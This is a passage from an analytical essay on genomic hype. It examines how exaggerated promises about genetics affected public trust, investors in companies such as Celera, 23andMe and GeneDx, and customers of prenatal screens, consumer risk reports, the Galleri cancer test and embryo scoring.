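Critics often say that hype destroys public trust in science, including trust in careful scientists. Samuel and Farsides cite social scientists who think broken promises about genetics have already had this effect. Sumner and colleagues warn that everyday misreporting can wear trust down, but neither team measured trust.

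Adams and colleagues cite a finding that only 37% of British adults trust scientific evidence, but a single figure can't show that trust has fallen or that hype is the reason. They predict that news better matched to the evidence would improve trust, but their trial did not test this. They also cite an experiment in which caveats made scientists seem less confident to readers without making the story less interesting. That result concerns reactions to one article and is little evidence of how years of disappointment affect people.

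The evidence that overstated forecasts have not damaged public trust is no better. Tens of thousands of families have joined the Generation Study after more than twenty-five years of such forecasts, but families who join a study are not typical of the public. In October 2026 Genomics England's *Public back genomics for prevention and personalised healthcare* reported broad support among people across England, on condition that programmes are fair and transparent, though Genomics England has an interest in that result. Staff told UCL that parents who declined to join the study mostly worried about how long it would keep their baby's data, what the data would be used for and whether taking part would affect their insurance, and that broken promises were not among the most common reasons.

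Trust might also survive because people never learn that a promise failed. Newspapers seldom cover follow-up studies, and few readers will remember in 2020 what a scientist forecast in 2003. Others may have discounted the forecasts from the start. In either case, steady trust would not show that hype is harmless, because a patient can still make a bad decision based on an exaggerated claim and never find out that it was exaggerated. To test the claim about trust directly, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they learn that a promise failed, and compare them with people who heard a more careful forecast.

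## Promises to investors

Share prices record how investors react to an exaggerated news story, while most other readers leave no record of their reaction. On Sunday 3 May 1998 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about angiostatin and endostatin, two experimental drugs that shrank tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply. Shares in EntreMed, the small Maryland company developing both drugs, had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52.

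The news was more than five months old. *Nature* had published the endostatin results in November 1997, and newspapers including the *Times* had reported them. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* says that EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25 then. They must have been at about $12 before that, so by May they had lost the whole gain. Nelson Campbell, EntreMed's finance chief, said that Monday's jump came from wider awareness of the research, not new findings.

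Because the findings were old, the jump almost entirely reflects publicity. CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) reported that the company's market value rose by $509 million in one day. Experts were warning that day that the drugs might not work in people and could take more than a decade to reach the market. The shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks.

The front-page placement arguably gave investors information, since the editors evidently thought the work important. The story also appeared to show James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicting a cure for cancer within two years. Watson wrote to the newspaper to deny making the prediction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*. Investors soon began buying shares in other companies with similar drugs, and one of them, Sugen, rose 20% in a day.

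Investors who paid $52 a share for EntreMed had backed a promising idea, but neither of the company's drugs won approval in the United States. Genentech's bevacizumab, which also attacks a tumour's blood supply, won approval in 2004 and became one of the best-selling cancer drugs.

### From expectation to price

A share is worth the profits its owner will eventually receive, discounted for the wait. For a supermarket chain, past profits are a reasonable guide. A young genomics company often has no profits and very little revenue, so investors have to guess how likely success is and how much it would be worth. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company is worth $386 million today. An investor who puts the chance at 20% would pay up to twice as much, and sales may not show which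 estimate was better for years.

When investors disagree, the optimists end up holding the shares. Suppose a share is really worth $10, ten investors estimate its value with errors that have a standard deviation of $4, and there are enough shares for three of them. The price settles near the third-highest estimate, which averages about $12.60. If a front-page story then brings in ninety more equally well-informed investors, the third-highest estimate averages about $17.80. The price has risen by about 40% although nobody has learned anything new about the company. EntreMed's jump was much larger, probably because many of the newcomers were also more hopeful than the specialists.

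Sceptics can push a share price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. This is difficult with a small company because few shares are available to borrow, and lenders charge more when demand is heavy and can ask for their shares back. The short seller's possible loss also has no limit, since the price can keep rising.

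Sellers don't have to wait for the evidence. Founders and early backers can usually sell their shares about six months after a company lists on the stock exchange, and the company can issue new shares whenever the price is high. A private company's backers can sell the whole business, as Grail's did when Illumina bought the cancer-testing company for about $8 billion in 2021, weeks before its largest trial began recruiting. All of this can happen without fabrication, as was found at Theranos, or misleading investors, as US regulators alleged that Zymergen, a biotechnology company that listed in 2021, had done.

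### The genomics bubble of 2000

By early 2000 investors were buying genomics shares much as they bought internet shares. MIT Technology Review's *Gene Stocks Take Off* (2000) described a dozen leading firms with no profits and soaring share prices. Shares in Myriad Genetics had risen 400% in four months. Jim McCamant, who published a newsletter on medical shares, thought the firms were overvalued and noted that many had no clear plan to make a profit.

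Osborne, an editor at BioWorld, reported that some companies were adding the word "genomics" to their names. Biotechnology companies raised $36.9 billion that year, more than three times the 1999 total. The analyst Elise Wang said that many people were "piling into the market just because they wanted to keep pace".

Shares in Celera, the public project's rival, reached $276 in late February. At the start of March the company sold new shares at $225 each and raised more than $900 million.

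On 14 March 2000, Clinton and Blair issued a joint statement proposing that human genome data be freely available. The statement did not change patent law, but after a White House briefing MSNBC reported that the US Patent Office had decided scientists could not patent individual genes. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) called such reports erroneous and put the day's losses at $10.4 billion. CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000) reports that Celera fell 25% to $142, Millennium Pharmaceuticals fell by a quarter and Human Genome Sciences fell by about a fifth. Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* reports a smaller fall for Celera, 19%, and a 27% fall for Incyte, which sold gene data.

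Three weeks later Clinton said that companies should be able to patent discoveries with specific commercial uses, and admitted that "Tony Blair and I crashed the market there for a day". Celera's shares rose 56% the day he spoke, according to BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000). The following Monday they fell 23% after Collins questioned the progress Celera had just announced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Celera’s Shares Fall as Rival Sounds Off*.

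| Date | Celera share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Low in the year to March 2000 | about $7 | |
| Late February 2000 | $276 | Height of the bubble |
| 14 March 2000 | $142 | Clinton and Blair's statement |
| 4 April 2000 | about $74 | Day before Clinton's clarification |
| 5 April 2000 | $115 | Clinton's clarification |
| 10 April 2000 | $100 | Collins questions Celera's progress |
| 2011 | $8 | Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, buys Celera |

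The mistaken reports about patents do not seem to fully explain the crash. Wang pointed out that the shares had started to slide earlier and called the statement "more like a nail in the coffin". Celera's share price supports this, as it fell by almost half between 14 March and 4 April, by which time investors had had plenty of time to learn that the reports were wrong. Someone who bought Celera shares at the peak and held them until Quest bought the company lost 97%.

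### Selling what others gave away

Celera, Incyte and similar companies expected to make money by selling drug makers access to gene databases, or by patenting genes and licensing the patents. Selling access worked only while the data stayed scarce, and the public project was giving its sequence away.

If a drug company values a complete private sequence at $10 million a year and the free public version at $9 million, it will pay at most $1 million a year for the private one. A database company could still charge for better software, for extra data such as the genomes of other species, or for being some months ahead. But that lead shrank with every public release, and most of it would be gone once the public sequence was finished.

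Investors could have worked this out well before March 2000, since the public laboratories had agreed on their release policy in 1996. The Clinton and Blair statement resembled the EntreMed story in that much of the information that moved share prices was already public.

Patents offered more lasting protection, which helps explain why a false report about them did so much damage. But a patent on a gene is worth little unless the gene leads to a product, which happened rarely and slowly.

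The companies that did best stopped relying on data. At the end of 2000 Wang expected more of them to "shift into product companies", and many did. Millennium's most important drug, the cancer treatment Velcade, came from a smaller company it had bought. The Japanese drug maker Takeda paid $8.8 billion for Millennium in 2008. Incyte left the database business and succeeded with a drug, approved in 2011, for a bone marrow disease.

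Human Genome Sciences did develop a drug from gene data. Its researchers found a protein involved in the immune system by searching their sequences, and in 2011 US regulators approved Benlysta, a lupus drug that blocks that protein. GSK bought the company the next year for about $3.6 billion. Even so, anyone who bought Millennium or Human Genome Sciences at the 2000 peak and kept the shares lost most of their money.

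### From sequencing machines to 23andMe

Pacific Biosciences, which makes sequencing machines, went public in the autumn of 2010, valued at $800 million. Investors heard forecasts that by 2013 its machines would sequence a human genome for $100 in about 15 minutes. According to Xconomy's *PacBio, the Post-Hype Sleeper of Genomics*, the machine weighed a ton and cost $700,000, few scientists bought one, and some buyers left it unused. Two years after the listing, the company was worth less than $70 million, and investors appeared to have lost $600 million in cash. Unlike most medical promises, the forecasts specified a price, a speed and a date, so their failure was soon publicly apparent.

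Under a new chief executive, Mike Hunkapiller, Pacific Biosciences improved its machine and found a niche. Illumina's machines were faster and cheaper, but those of Pacific Biosciences could produce very accurate genomes of bacteria and detect large structural changes that other machines missed. In 2018 Illumina agreed to buy the company for $1.2 billion, but it abandoned the deal in early 2020 after competition authorities objected. Pacific Biosciences' technology also helped researchers fill the last gaps in the human genome in 2022, because it reads long stretches of DNA at once and so handles repetitive regions better.

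A second boom came in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had put testing in the news and interest rates were close to zero. Low rates make distant profits more valuable. A company with a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion in ten years, and otherwise nothing, is worth $386 million today at a 10% discount rate and $614 million at 5%.

Many companies went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money on the stock exchange and then looks for a business to buy. Companies that went public this way commonly published revenue forecasts for years ahead, which firms in an ordinary listing tend to avoid for fear of lawsuits.

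23andMe, which sells DNA tests to the public, went public in June 2021 through a deal that valued it at $3.5 billion and raised about $592 million, according to ElevenFlo, a website that covers bankruptcies. Its value later peaked at about $6 billion. About three-quarters of its revenue came from consumer tests, which most people buy only once. Much of investors' hope rested on its database of customers' DNA, which drug makers could search for new drug targets.

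GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe in 2018 for exclusive use of its database. The two companies started more than 50 drug programmes but brought no drug to market. In 2023 GSK switched to a one-year, non-exclusive licence for $20 million. Celera's investors had also bet that drug makers would keep paying for access to genetic data. 23andMe's difficulty was the long process of turning a genetic association into a drug, rather than competition from a free public copy of its data.

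23andMe paid $400 million for Lemonaid, an online doctor service that it eventually sold for $10 million. A data breach in 2023 exposed personal information from about 6.9 million profiles. In September 2024 all seven independent directors resigned after failing to agree with the co-founder and chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, on a plan to take the company private. The company lost $1.79 billion from 2020 to the end of 2024. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when its shares were worth about $50 million. Bad management and the breach make the company's failure a poor test of whether genetic databases have commercial value.

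Fortune (2025) reported that a nonprofit run by Wojcicki had agreed to buy almost all of 23andMe for $305 million, outbidding the drug maker Regeneron's $256 million. The price could be far higher than the value of the shares because the buyer was paying for the assets, and shareholders would be paid only after everyone else with a claim on the old company.

When the bankruptcy plan took effect in December 2025, shareholders received interests in a trust in exchange for their shares (FINRA, *Uniform Practice Advisory (UPC #124-25)*, 2025). The trust pays creditors before former shareholders, and it is still settling claims. In July 2026 the Plan Administration Trust (2026) asked the court to approve $18 million for 42 governmental claimants, who had sought about $100 billion over the breach.

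Invitae, which sold genetic tests mainly through doctors, failed for a different reason. Its tests were in demand, and its revenue was about $516 million in 2022. But it priced the tests low, expecting volume to eventually bring profit, and borrowed heavily while buying other companies. Its shares traded above $50 at the end of 2020. In February 2024 it filed for bankruptcy with about $1.5 billion of debt, and the laboratory company Labcorp bought most of the business for $239 million. Shareholders were left with nothing. Invitae's failed promise was about costs, so a reader of its accounts could have doubted it without knowing any genetics.

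### GeneDx

GeneDx has recovered from the same boom. It mostly tests children with suspected rare diseases by sequencing either the whole genome or the exome, the small part that codes for proteins. Rare disease is the part of medicine where genomics has succeeded most clearly. The listed company began as Sema4, which went public through a SPAC in 2021, bought GeneDx the next year, closed its own struggling testing business and took the GeneDx name. Its shares rose from less than $3 at the start of 2024 to $170.87 by late 2025 or 2026.

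In February 2026, GeneDx repeated its forecast that revenue for the year would be between $540 million and $555 million (GeneDx, 2026). Ten weeks later, it cut the forecast to between $475 million and $490 million. It was still performing 34% more exome and genome tests than a year earlier, but judging by its figures, revenue per test had dropped from about $3,750 in the previous quarter to about $3,300. It also wrote off $31 million connected with Fabric Genomics, which it had recently acquired.

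The shares fell 49%, and shareholders sued, alleging that GeneDx had misrepresented how an acquisition was performing. These unproven allegations come from *GeneDx Holdings Securities Fraud Class Action Result of Acquisition Performance Misrepresentations* (2026), an advertisement for clients by the law firm Kahn Swick & Foti. Whether or not anyone was misled, the forecast was wrong, and investors found out in ten weeks. Because GeneDx has real sales, its shareholders can check its promises against results every three months, which Celera's shareholders largely could not do.

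GeneDx's revenue has since grown from $102.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $114.4 million in the second and $123.1 million in the third. It needs about $135 million in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its reduced forecast. The company had accumulated losses of $1.44 billion by the end of March. Its share price was $65.72 on 9 November, which valued it at $1.96 billion (Walen, 2026, *GeneDx (NASDAQ:WGS) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.21 EPS*).

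GeneDx has recovered, but its first investors have not. Its May filing lists warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, exercisable at $379.50. That price was $11.50 when the company listed, and it rose because GeneDx later combined every 33 shares into one. By November, someone who had paid $10 a share for the SPAC, equivalent to $330 now, had lost 80%, while someone who had bought at the start of 2024 had more than twenty times their money.

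### The defence of bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez argues that major new technologies usually arrive with a financial bubble, which pays for more construction than cautious investors would. When the bubble bursts, investors lose their money, but the infrastructure survives and others can use it cheaply. Railways in nineteenth-century Britain and fibre-optic cable in the 1990s are the usual examples. Bill Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, argues more narrowly that a bubble can be worth its cost if it finances something of lasting use, and if the money comes from shares instead of bank loans, so that the crash doesn't also damage the banks.

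Genomics provides some evidence that money raised during a hype cycle can pay for useful products. Illumina listed in July 2000, when investors were still eager to buy into genomics, and later built the machines that brought the price of sequencing a genome down to $1,000. Human Genome Sciences needed about twelve years to get from discovering a protein to an approved lupus drug, and could afford the wait partly because it had raised so much money in 2000. Pacific Biosciences quickly spent its investors' money but still produced a useful instrument.

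Falling share prices also overstate the loss to society. If one person sells Celera at $276 and the buyer sells at $8, most of the buyer's loss is the seller's gain. Society's loss is the labour and equipment that companies pay for with the money they raise, and that could have been used for something else.

The most useful infrastructure of the period was the reference sequence, which taxpayers and a charity paid for. Much of the private money invested in gene databases duplicated data that was about to be free. The case for bubbles has the same weakness as Hirschman's Hiding Hand, because people remember the ones that left something useful behind, such as railways. Genomics is a single case and can't show whether bubbles are worth having. Economists would also need to count the bubbles that left little behind and estimate what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

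Misleading investors is wrong even when a bubble leaves something valuable behind. Patients and laboratories around the world have gained from cheap sequencing, but the losses fell on whoever held the shares when expectations changed, and most of those people had invested for profit rather than to support science. Lo's calculations suggest that investors would finance many risky projects even if they were told the real odds, provided someone pooled enough of the projects together.

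## Promises to customers

Customers who believe an exaggerated claim about a genetic test may lose money, as investors may, but they may also make a medical decision because of it, such as skipping a mammogram or ending a pregnancy. The problem is hard for them to notice because the laboratory has often read their DNA correctly, and the error is in the seller's explanation of what the results mean.

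### Rare diseases and false alarms

Suppose a prenatal test looks for a disease that affects 1 in 20,000 babies. The test detects 99% of affected babies (its sensitivity) and gives a correct negative result for 99.9% of the others (its specificity). If a million pregnant women take the test, about 50 will be carrying an affected baby, and the test will detect nearly all of these cases. It will also give false positives for 0.1% of the other 999,950, or about 1,000. Only about 50 of the 1,050 positive results will be correct, so the test's positive predictive value is just under 5%.

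The same calculation works for any test. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| Prevalence | Positive results that are right, for the same test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

A seller could truthfully call this test 99.9% accurate, but a doctor who told every one of the million women that her baby was unaffected would be right 99.995% of the time. Improving sensitivity would hardly help, because the test already detects almost every case. Raising specificity to 99.99% would lift the positive predictive value to 33%.

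Even a positive result that is correct only about 5% of the time is informative, because it raises the chance of disease from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 20. That is a good reason to have a more reliable test, but buyers can be harmed if they mistake the result for a diagnosis.

Prenatal blood tests work well for Down's syndrome, which is fairly common, but laboratories later added much rarer conditions in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing. Sarah Kliff and Aatish Bhatia of the *New York Times* examined the tests for five of these conditions in January 2022 and found that about 85% of positive results were wrong. The figure was 81% for DiGeorge syndrome, which affects about 1 in 4,000 babies, and 93% for Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes, which affect about 1 in 20,000. Companies had advertised the tests with phrases like "total confidence", and many of their brochures did not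 explain how often a positive result would be false. Natera screened more than 400,000 pregnancies for one of these conditions in 2020.

Amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the fetus, can settle the question, but not every woman has it. Kliff and Bhatia cited a 2014 study in which 6% of women with a positive result ended the pregnancy without a confirming test. In April 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients and doctors not to rely on these screens alone. A screen can be wrong about the fetus even when the laboratory reads the DNA correctly, because most of the "fetal" DNA in a woman's blood comes from the placenta, which sometimes carries a change that the fetus lacks.

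The tests have since improved. Dar and colleagues (2022) followed more than 18,000 pregnancies and checked the babies' DNA for the change that causes DiGeorge syndrome. The original method was right in 24% of positive results, and a revised method was right in 53%. These figures are rough because the study included only 12 affected babies, and Natera paid for it. Still, the companies' early claims would probably have been closer to the truth if they had made them later.

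### The first consumer risk reports

In November 2007, 23andMe and the Icelandic company deCODE genetics (whose service was called deCODEme) began selling healthy people estimates of their risk of common diseases for a little under $1,000. Customers sent in saliva or a cheek swab, and the laboratory measured hundreds of thousands of variants. Both services were close to the one Collins had imagined for his patient John.

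The companies started with the average risk of a disease and adjusted it for each relevant variant they tested. For example, if the average risk is 20% and a customer has variants that multiply it by 1.2 and 1.3, the company reports a risk of 31%. A rival that also tests a third variant, which multiplies this customer's risk by 0.6, reports 19%. The same customer is told that their risk is above average by one company and slightly below average by the other, even though both read the DNA correctly.

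Ng and colleagues (2009), a team that included Craig Venter, found this pattern when they sent samples from five people to 23andMe and a third company, Navigenics. The two laboratories agreed on more than 99.7% of the variants that both had measured. But for seven of the thirteen diseases compared, they agreed on the direction of the risk in half the cases or fewer. The companies had chosen different variants and defined average risk differently. Navigenics gave men and women separate averages, for example, while 23andMe mainly adjusted for age.

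The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, then tried the tests undercover. In July 2010 it reported that its staff had bought ten tests from each of four companies, at $299 to $999 per test. Five volunteers each sent every company two samples, one with their true details and one with a false age or ethnic background. The companies often contradicted each other. One man's risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average, depending on the company. Another man, who had needed a pacemaker for an irregular heartbeat thirteen years earlier, was told that he had a reduced risk of that condition. Volunteers of African or Asian descent could not get complete results, because researchers had mostly studied people of European descent.

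The GAO's investigators also telephoned fifteen companies while posing as customers, and judged that ten had used deceptive or questionable marketing. The fifteen were not a random sample of the industry. Two claimed that they could use a customer's DNA to create supplements that would cure disease. One expert told the investigators that the most accurate approach would be to collect customers' DNA and family history, throw away the DNA and predict from the family history.

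### The FDA's letter to 23andMe

By 2013, 23andMe had cut its price to $99 and was advertising health reports on 254 diseases and conditions. On 22 November the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the reports. The agency considered the service a medical device that needed authorisation, and wrote that after more than fourteen meetings and hundreds of emails it still had no assurance that the company had validated its claims. It was concerned that a woman with a false positive result for BRCA mutations, which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, might have unnecessary surgery, and that patients might change their warfarin dose because of a result without asking a doctor. Two weeks later the company stopped selling health reports to new customers but continued to sell ancestry reports.

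Robert Green and Nita Farahany argued in *Nature* (2014) that the FDA was being overcautious, because research had not found that customers panicked or rushed into treatment. The largest study supporting them was by Bloss, Schork and Topol (2011), who followed 2,037 people for several months after they received risk reports. The participants were no more anxious than before, and more than 90% showed no distress about the results, but they had not changed their diet or exercise either. The finding undermines both the fear of harm and the companies' claim that the reports were a step towards prevention. It also provides little evidence about BRCA results, where a single error could lead to an operation.

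23andMe then did what the FDA had asked. In 2015 the agency authorised a report telling people whether they carried a variant for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease. In April 2017 it authorised reports on inherited risk for ten conditions, including late-onset Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, after the company showed that it read the variants accurately and that ordinary people understood the reports. Most of these reports relied on a few variants with well-established effects. The drop from 254 conditions to ten is a fair measure of how far the company's original claims had exceeded the evidence it could produce.

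An accurate, authorised genetic test report can still mislead customers. In March 2018 the FDA allowed 23andMe to report three BRCA mutations, out of more than a thousand known harmful ones. About 2% of Ashkenazi Jewish women carry one of the three, but almost nobody else does. Researchers at Invitae, a competitor, calculated in 2019 that a test for only those three would miss nearly 90% of people with a harmful BRCA mutation. The report includes a warning about this, but buyers can easily misread "no variants detected".

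Some customers also download their raw data to look up other variants. As with tests for rare diseases, most positive results for a rare variant can be false. Weedon and colleagues (2021) compared the kind of chip that consumer companies use with full sequencing in almost 50,000 people. The chips were right more than 99% of the time for common variants, but only about 4% of their positive results for rare harmful BRCA variants were correct.

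23andMe also began giving customers a polygenic score for type 2 diabetes in 2019. It did not seek FDA authorisation because it considered the score general wellness information. The company kept selling health reports through its bankruptcy and sale.

### A blood test for many cancers

The Californian company Grail promises healthy people more from its Galleri blood test than any of these reports did. Dying cells, including tumour cells, release fragments of DNA into the blood. DNA carries chemical tags, known as methylation, in patterns that differ between tissues and change in cancer. Galleri checks the fragments for patterns that suggest cancer and predicts which organ the fragments come from. It can detect signals from more than 50 types of cancer, dozens of which have no screening test. Anyone with a positive result needs scans or a biopsy to find out whether they have a tumour.

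Grail began selling Galleri in 2021 as a laboratory developed test, according to MedTech Dive. A single laboratory designs and runs such a test itself. The FDA has mostly left such tests alone, and a federal court in Texas struck down its 2024 rule to regulate them like other devices. Grail could therefore sell Galleri without showing that it helped patients. American buyers typically pay $700 or more themselves, and GRAIL (2026) reported selling more than 185,000 tests in 2025.

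Early buyers had little evidence to go on. In one study, all 6,662 participants took the test, so there was no comparison group. According to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians, 38% of the positive results were correct and the test caught 29% of the cancers. A study like this can measure clinical validity, but it can't show whether taking the test leaves people better off. Advisers to the FDA concluded that data from routine practice could not establish whether such tests reduce cancer deaths.

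To its credit, Grail paid for a trial that could answer part of the question but also embarrass the company. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues reported the main results in September 2026 in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial, NHS-Galleri, randomly divided 142,250 people in England, aged 50 to 77 when invited, into two equal groups. All gave blood at the start and were invited back after one and two years. The laboratory tested one group's samples and stored the other's. Staff contacted only the people with positive results and referred them for urgent investigation, so the other participants didn't know which group they were in. Nearly nine in ten people in the trial came back for the third visit.

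The trial's main question, or primary endpoint, was whether testing reduced the number of cancers found at stage III, when the cancer has usually spread nearby, or stage IV, when it has spread to distant parts of the body. The researchers counted twelve cancers, including lung, bowel and pancreatic cancer, that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. They had expected a reduction of about 20%.

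| Outcome after three rounds | Tested group | Untested group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV, twelve cancers (primary endpoint) | 706 | 688 | 1.03 |
| Stage IV, twelve cancers | 342 | 397 | 0.86 |
| Stage III, twelve cancers | 360 | 287 | 1.25 |
| Stage I or II, twelve cancers | 647 | 559 | 1.16 |
| Cancers diagnosed in an emergency, all types | 225 | 286 | 0.79 |
| People diagnosed with any cancer | 3,637 | 3,400 | 1.07 |

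There was no reduction in late-stage cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the main ratio ran from 0.92 to 1.14, which is hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 8% over this period, let alone 20%. The stage III row uses a slightly different counting method, so the stages don't add up exactly.

The secondary results are more encouraging but only suggestive, because the researchers had agreed beforehand to stop formal testing if the primary endpoint failed. Stage IV cancers were 14% lower in the tested group, though the confidence interval just reached no difference. Emergency diagnoses, which tend to have poor outcomes, were a fifth lower. The tested group also had 237 more people diagnosed with cancer. Some of that excess will probably disappear as more cancers turn up in the untested group, and some may be overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused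 trouble. Sasieni and colleagues think overdiagnosis is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in earlier studies people whose cancers the test detected survived about as long as cancer patients in general, but they can't yet distinguish the two explanations using their own data.

### What a Galleri result tells the buyer

In the same month, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) reported how accurate the individual results were in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*. Over three rounds the laboratory ran 197,146 usable tests, of which 1,801 were positive. Doctors diagnosed a new cancer within a year of 937 of the positive tests, or 52%.

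That is more than ten times better than the prenatal test in the earlier example, although Galleri's specificity was lower (99.55%) and its sensitivity much lower (31%). The difference is due to prevalence, because Galleri tests older people for every cancer at once, and about 1 in 65 of them will be diagnosed with cancer within a year. The positive predictive value fell from 58% in the first round to 46% in the third, because the first round found many of the cancers that had built up over the years. People who buy the test every year should expect something like the later figure.

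Negative results need more careful interpretation. Neal and colleagues report that 98.9% of people with a negative result had no cancer diagnosis in the following year. But 98.5% of everyone tested had none, so a negative result lowers the risk of a diagnosis that year only from about 1 in 65 to 1 in 92. The test missed more than two-thirds of the cancers that doctors found within the year. It detected 89% of liver and bile duct cancers but only 4 of 157 melanomas. Doctors found two-thirds of the missed cancers at stage I or II, when treatment works best.

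Some accurate figures in Grail's publicity are easy to misread. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) says in its opening summary that the test finds "roughly four to seven times more cancers than standard of care alone". In the NHS trial, screening of any kind detected cancer in 1,173 people in the tested group and 290 in the other, about four times as many. But doctors also find cancer when patients come in with symptoms. Counting those cases, 7% more people were diagnosed with cancer in the tested group.

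### Grail's defence and the critics' reply

Grail had announced the missed endpoint in February 2026 but emphasized the better news. Bob Ragusa, then its chief executive, told CLP, a magazine for laboratory professionals, that the trial was the "strongest evidence to date" that such testing can shift the stage at which doctors find cancer across a population. According to Pathology in Practice, the company said that stage III cancers had been more common than it expected and that longer follow-up might show a stronger effect.

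Moran (2026), in *ASCO 2026*, reports that Grail made a more specific argument in June. The company wanted to discount the first round of testing because, it said, later rounds better represent an established screening programme. Stage III and IV cancers were 19% more common in the tested group in the first round, 5% less common in the second and 12% less common in the third. Stage IV cancers alone were 9%, 22% and 26% less common. Grail's reading is medically plausible, because a first screen turns up advanced cancers that were already there and other screening trials have taken years to show a benefit. Sasieni and colleagues also suggest that some of the extra stage III cancers would otherwise have reached stage IV.

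Dropping the first round also biases the comparison in the test's favour. Testing brings some diagnoses forward from the second and third years to the first. Those cancers count against the test in the first round, then are missing from the tested group's later totals because doctors have already found them. An analysis that starts in the second year therefore includes the later drop in diagnoses but not the earlier rise. Randomisation guaranteed a fair comparison only when counting starts on the first day of the trial. Grail put forward this analysis after the trial had failed on its main measure.

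*Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes the editorial that accompanied the trial, whose answer on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was an "unambiguous 'no'". Levin-Scherz, a doctor who advises employers on health benefits, adds that major American health plans don't cover Galleri, and that employers who pay for it will spend more without good evidence of benefit at the population level.

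Even a drop in late-stage cancers would have left open the most important question, whether screening prevents deaths. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, written before the results, notes that cancer screening trials have normally measured deaths and that NHS-Galleri was the first to use late-stage cancer as its main outcome. Grail chose this measure because deaths take longer to count. The shortcut is risky. In a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, Menon and colleagues (2021) reported that one screening method had reduced stage IV cancer by about a quarter, but that the women screened were no less likely to die of the disease. NHS-Galleri's researchers will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visit, although the trial was not large enough to guarantee a clear answer.

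Screening also affects people who don't take the test. According to the medical news service epocrates, Mann and colleagues (2026) found modest delays in cancer diagnosis in parts of England where the trial was running, probably because the extra referrals took up scanner and specialist time.

### What regulators have decided

The health service in England waited for evidence. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* describes a plan to pilot the test separately, but only if early results looked extremely promising. Officials saw a confidential report on the first year and decided not to run the pilot.

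In the United States, Grail applied for FDA approval in January 2026. The agency's outside advisers met on 23 September, the day after the trial papers appeared. They voted 10 to 0 that Galleri is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. Victor van Berkel, a surgeon who voted in favour, said "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one", according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). The panel also objected to the phrase "early detection", because Grail had not shown that the test was effective for that purpose.

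The panel and the journal's editorial don't necessarily conflict, because a doctor can think that an informed person of 60 should be free to buy Galleri and also that a health service should not offer it to millions. But the panel was judging an unusual application. ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026) reports that the application included only the first year of the British data, and that the FDA regards the version now on sale as a different product from the one used in the two main studies. To link the new version to those studies, Grail ran it on frozen blood samples. This helps explain why the application gave a positive predictive value of about 66%, well above the trial's 52%.

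As of early December the FDA had not announced a decision. In August Grail's chief executive, Josh Ofman, expected approval in the first part of 2027. The missed endpoint has not hurt sales. In the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the announcement, the company sold more than 61,000 tests, 35% more than a year earlier (GRAIL, 2026). Each test costs about $700, so customers are spending roughly $147,000 for every cancer that Galleri detects, and doctors would have found some of those cancers soon anyway.

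Galleri works as designed in the laboratory, and its false alarms are rare. Buyers care most about whether taking the test makes them less likely to suffer or die from cancer, and Grail's claim on this point went beyond the evidence. The answer was unknown in 2021 and still is.

### Scoring embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to transfer first. A clinic can test a few cells from each. When both partners carry a variant for cystic fibrosis, this is an established and reliable way to avoid having a child with the disease. Several American companies now also sell polygenic scores that rank embryos by their risk of common diseases and by traits such as height.

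Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that uses the slogan "Have your best baby", makes some of the boldest claims. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that the company says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. For intelligence, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos.

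That appears to be the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. If so, it is about twice what parents would gain, because without the test they would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one. The expected gain is then about 7 points, even if the model is right.

The accuracy the model would need depends on how much the embryos differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Among ten embryos, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, as with the ten project estimates discussed earlier, and the lowest is equally far below. Scores among one couple's embryos have about half the variance of scores among strangers.

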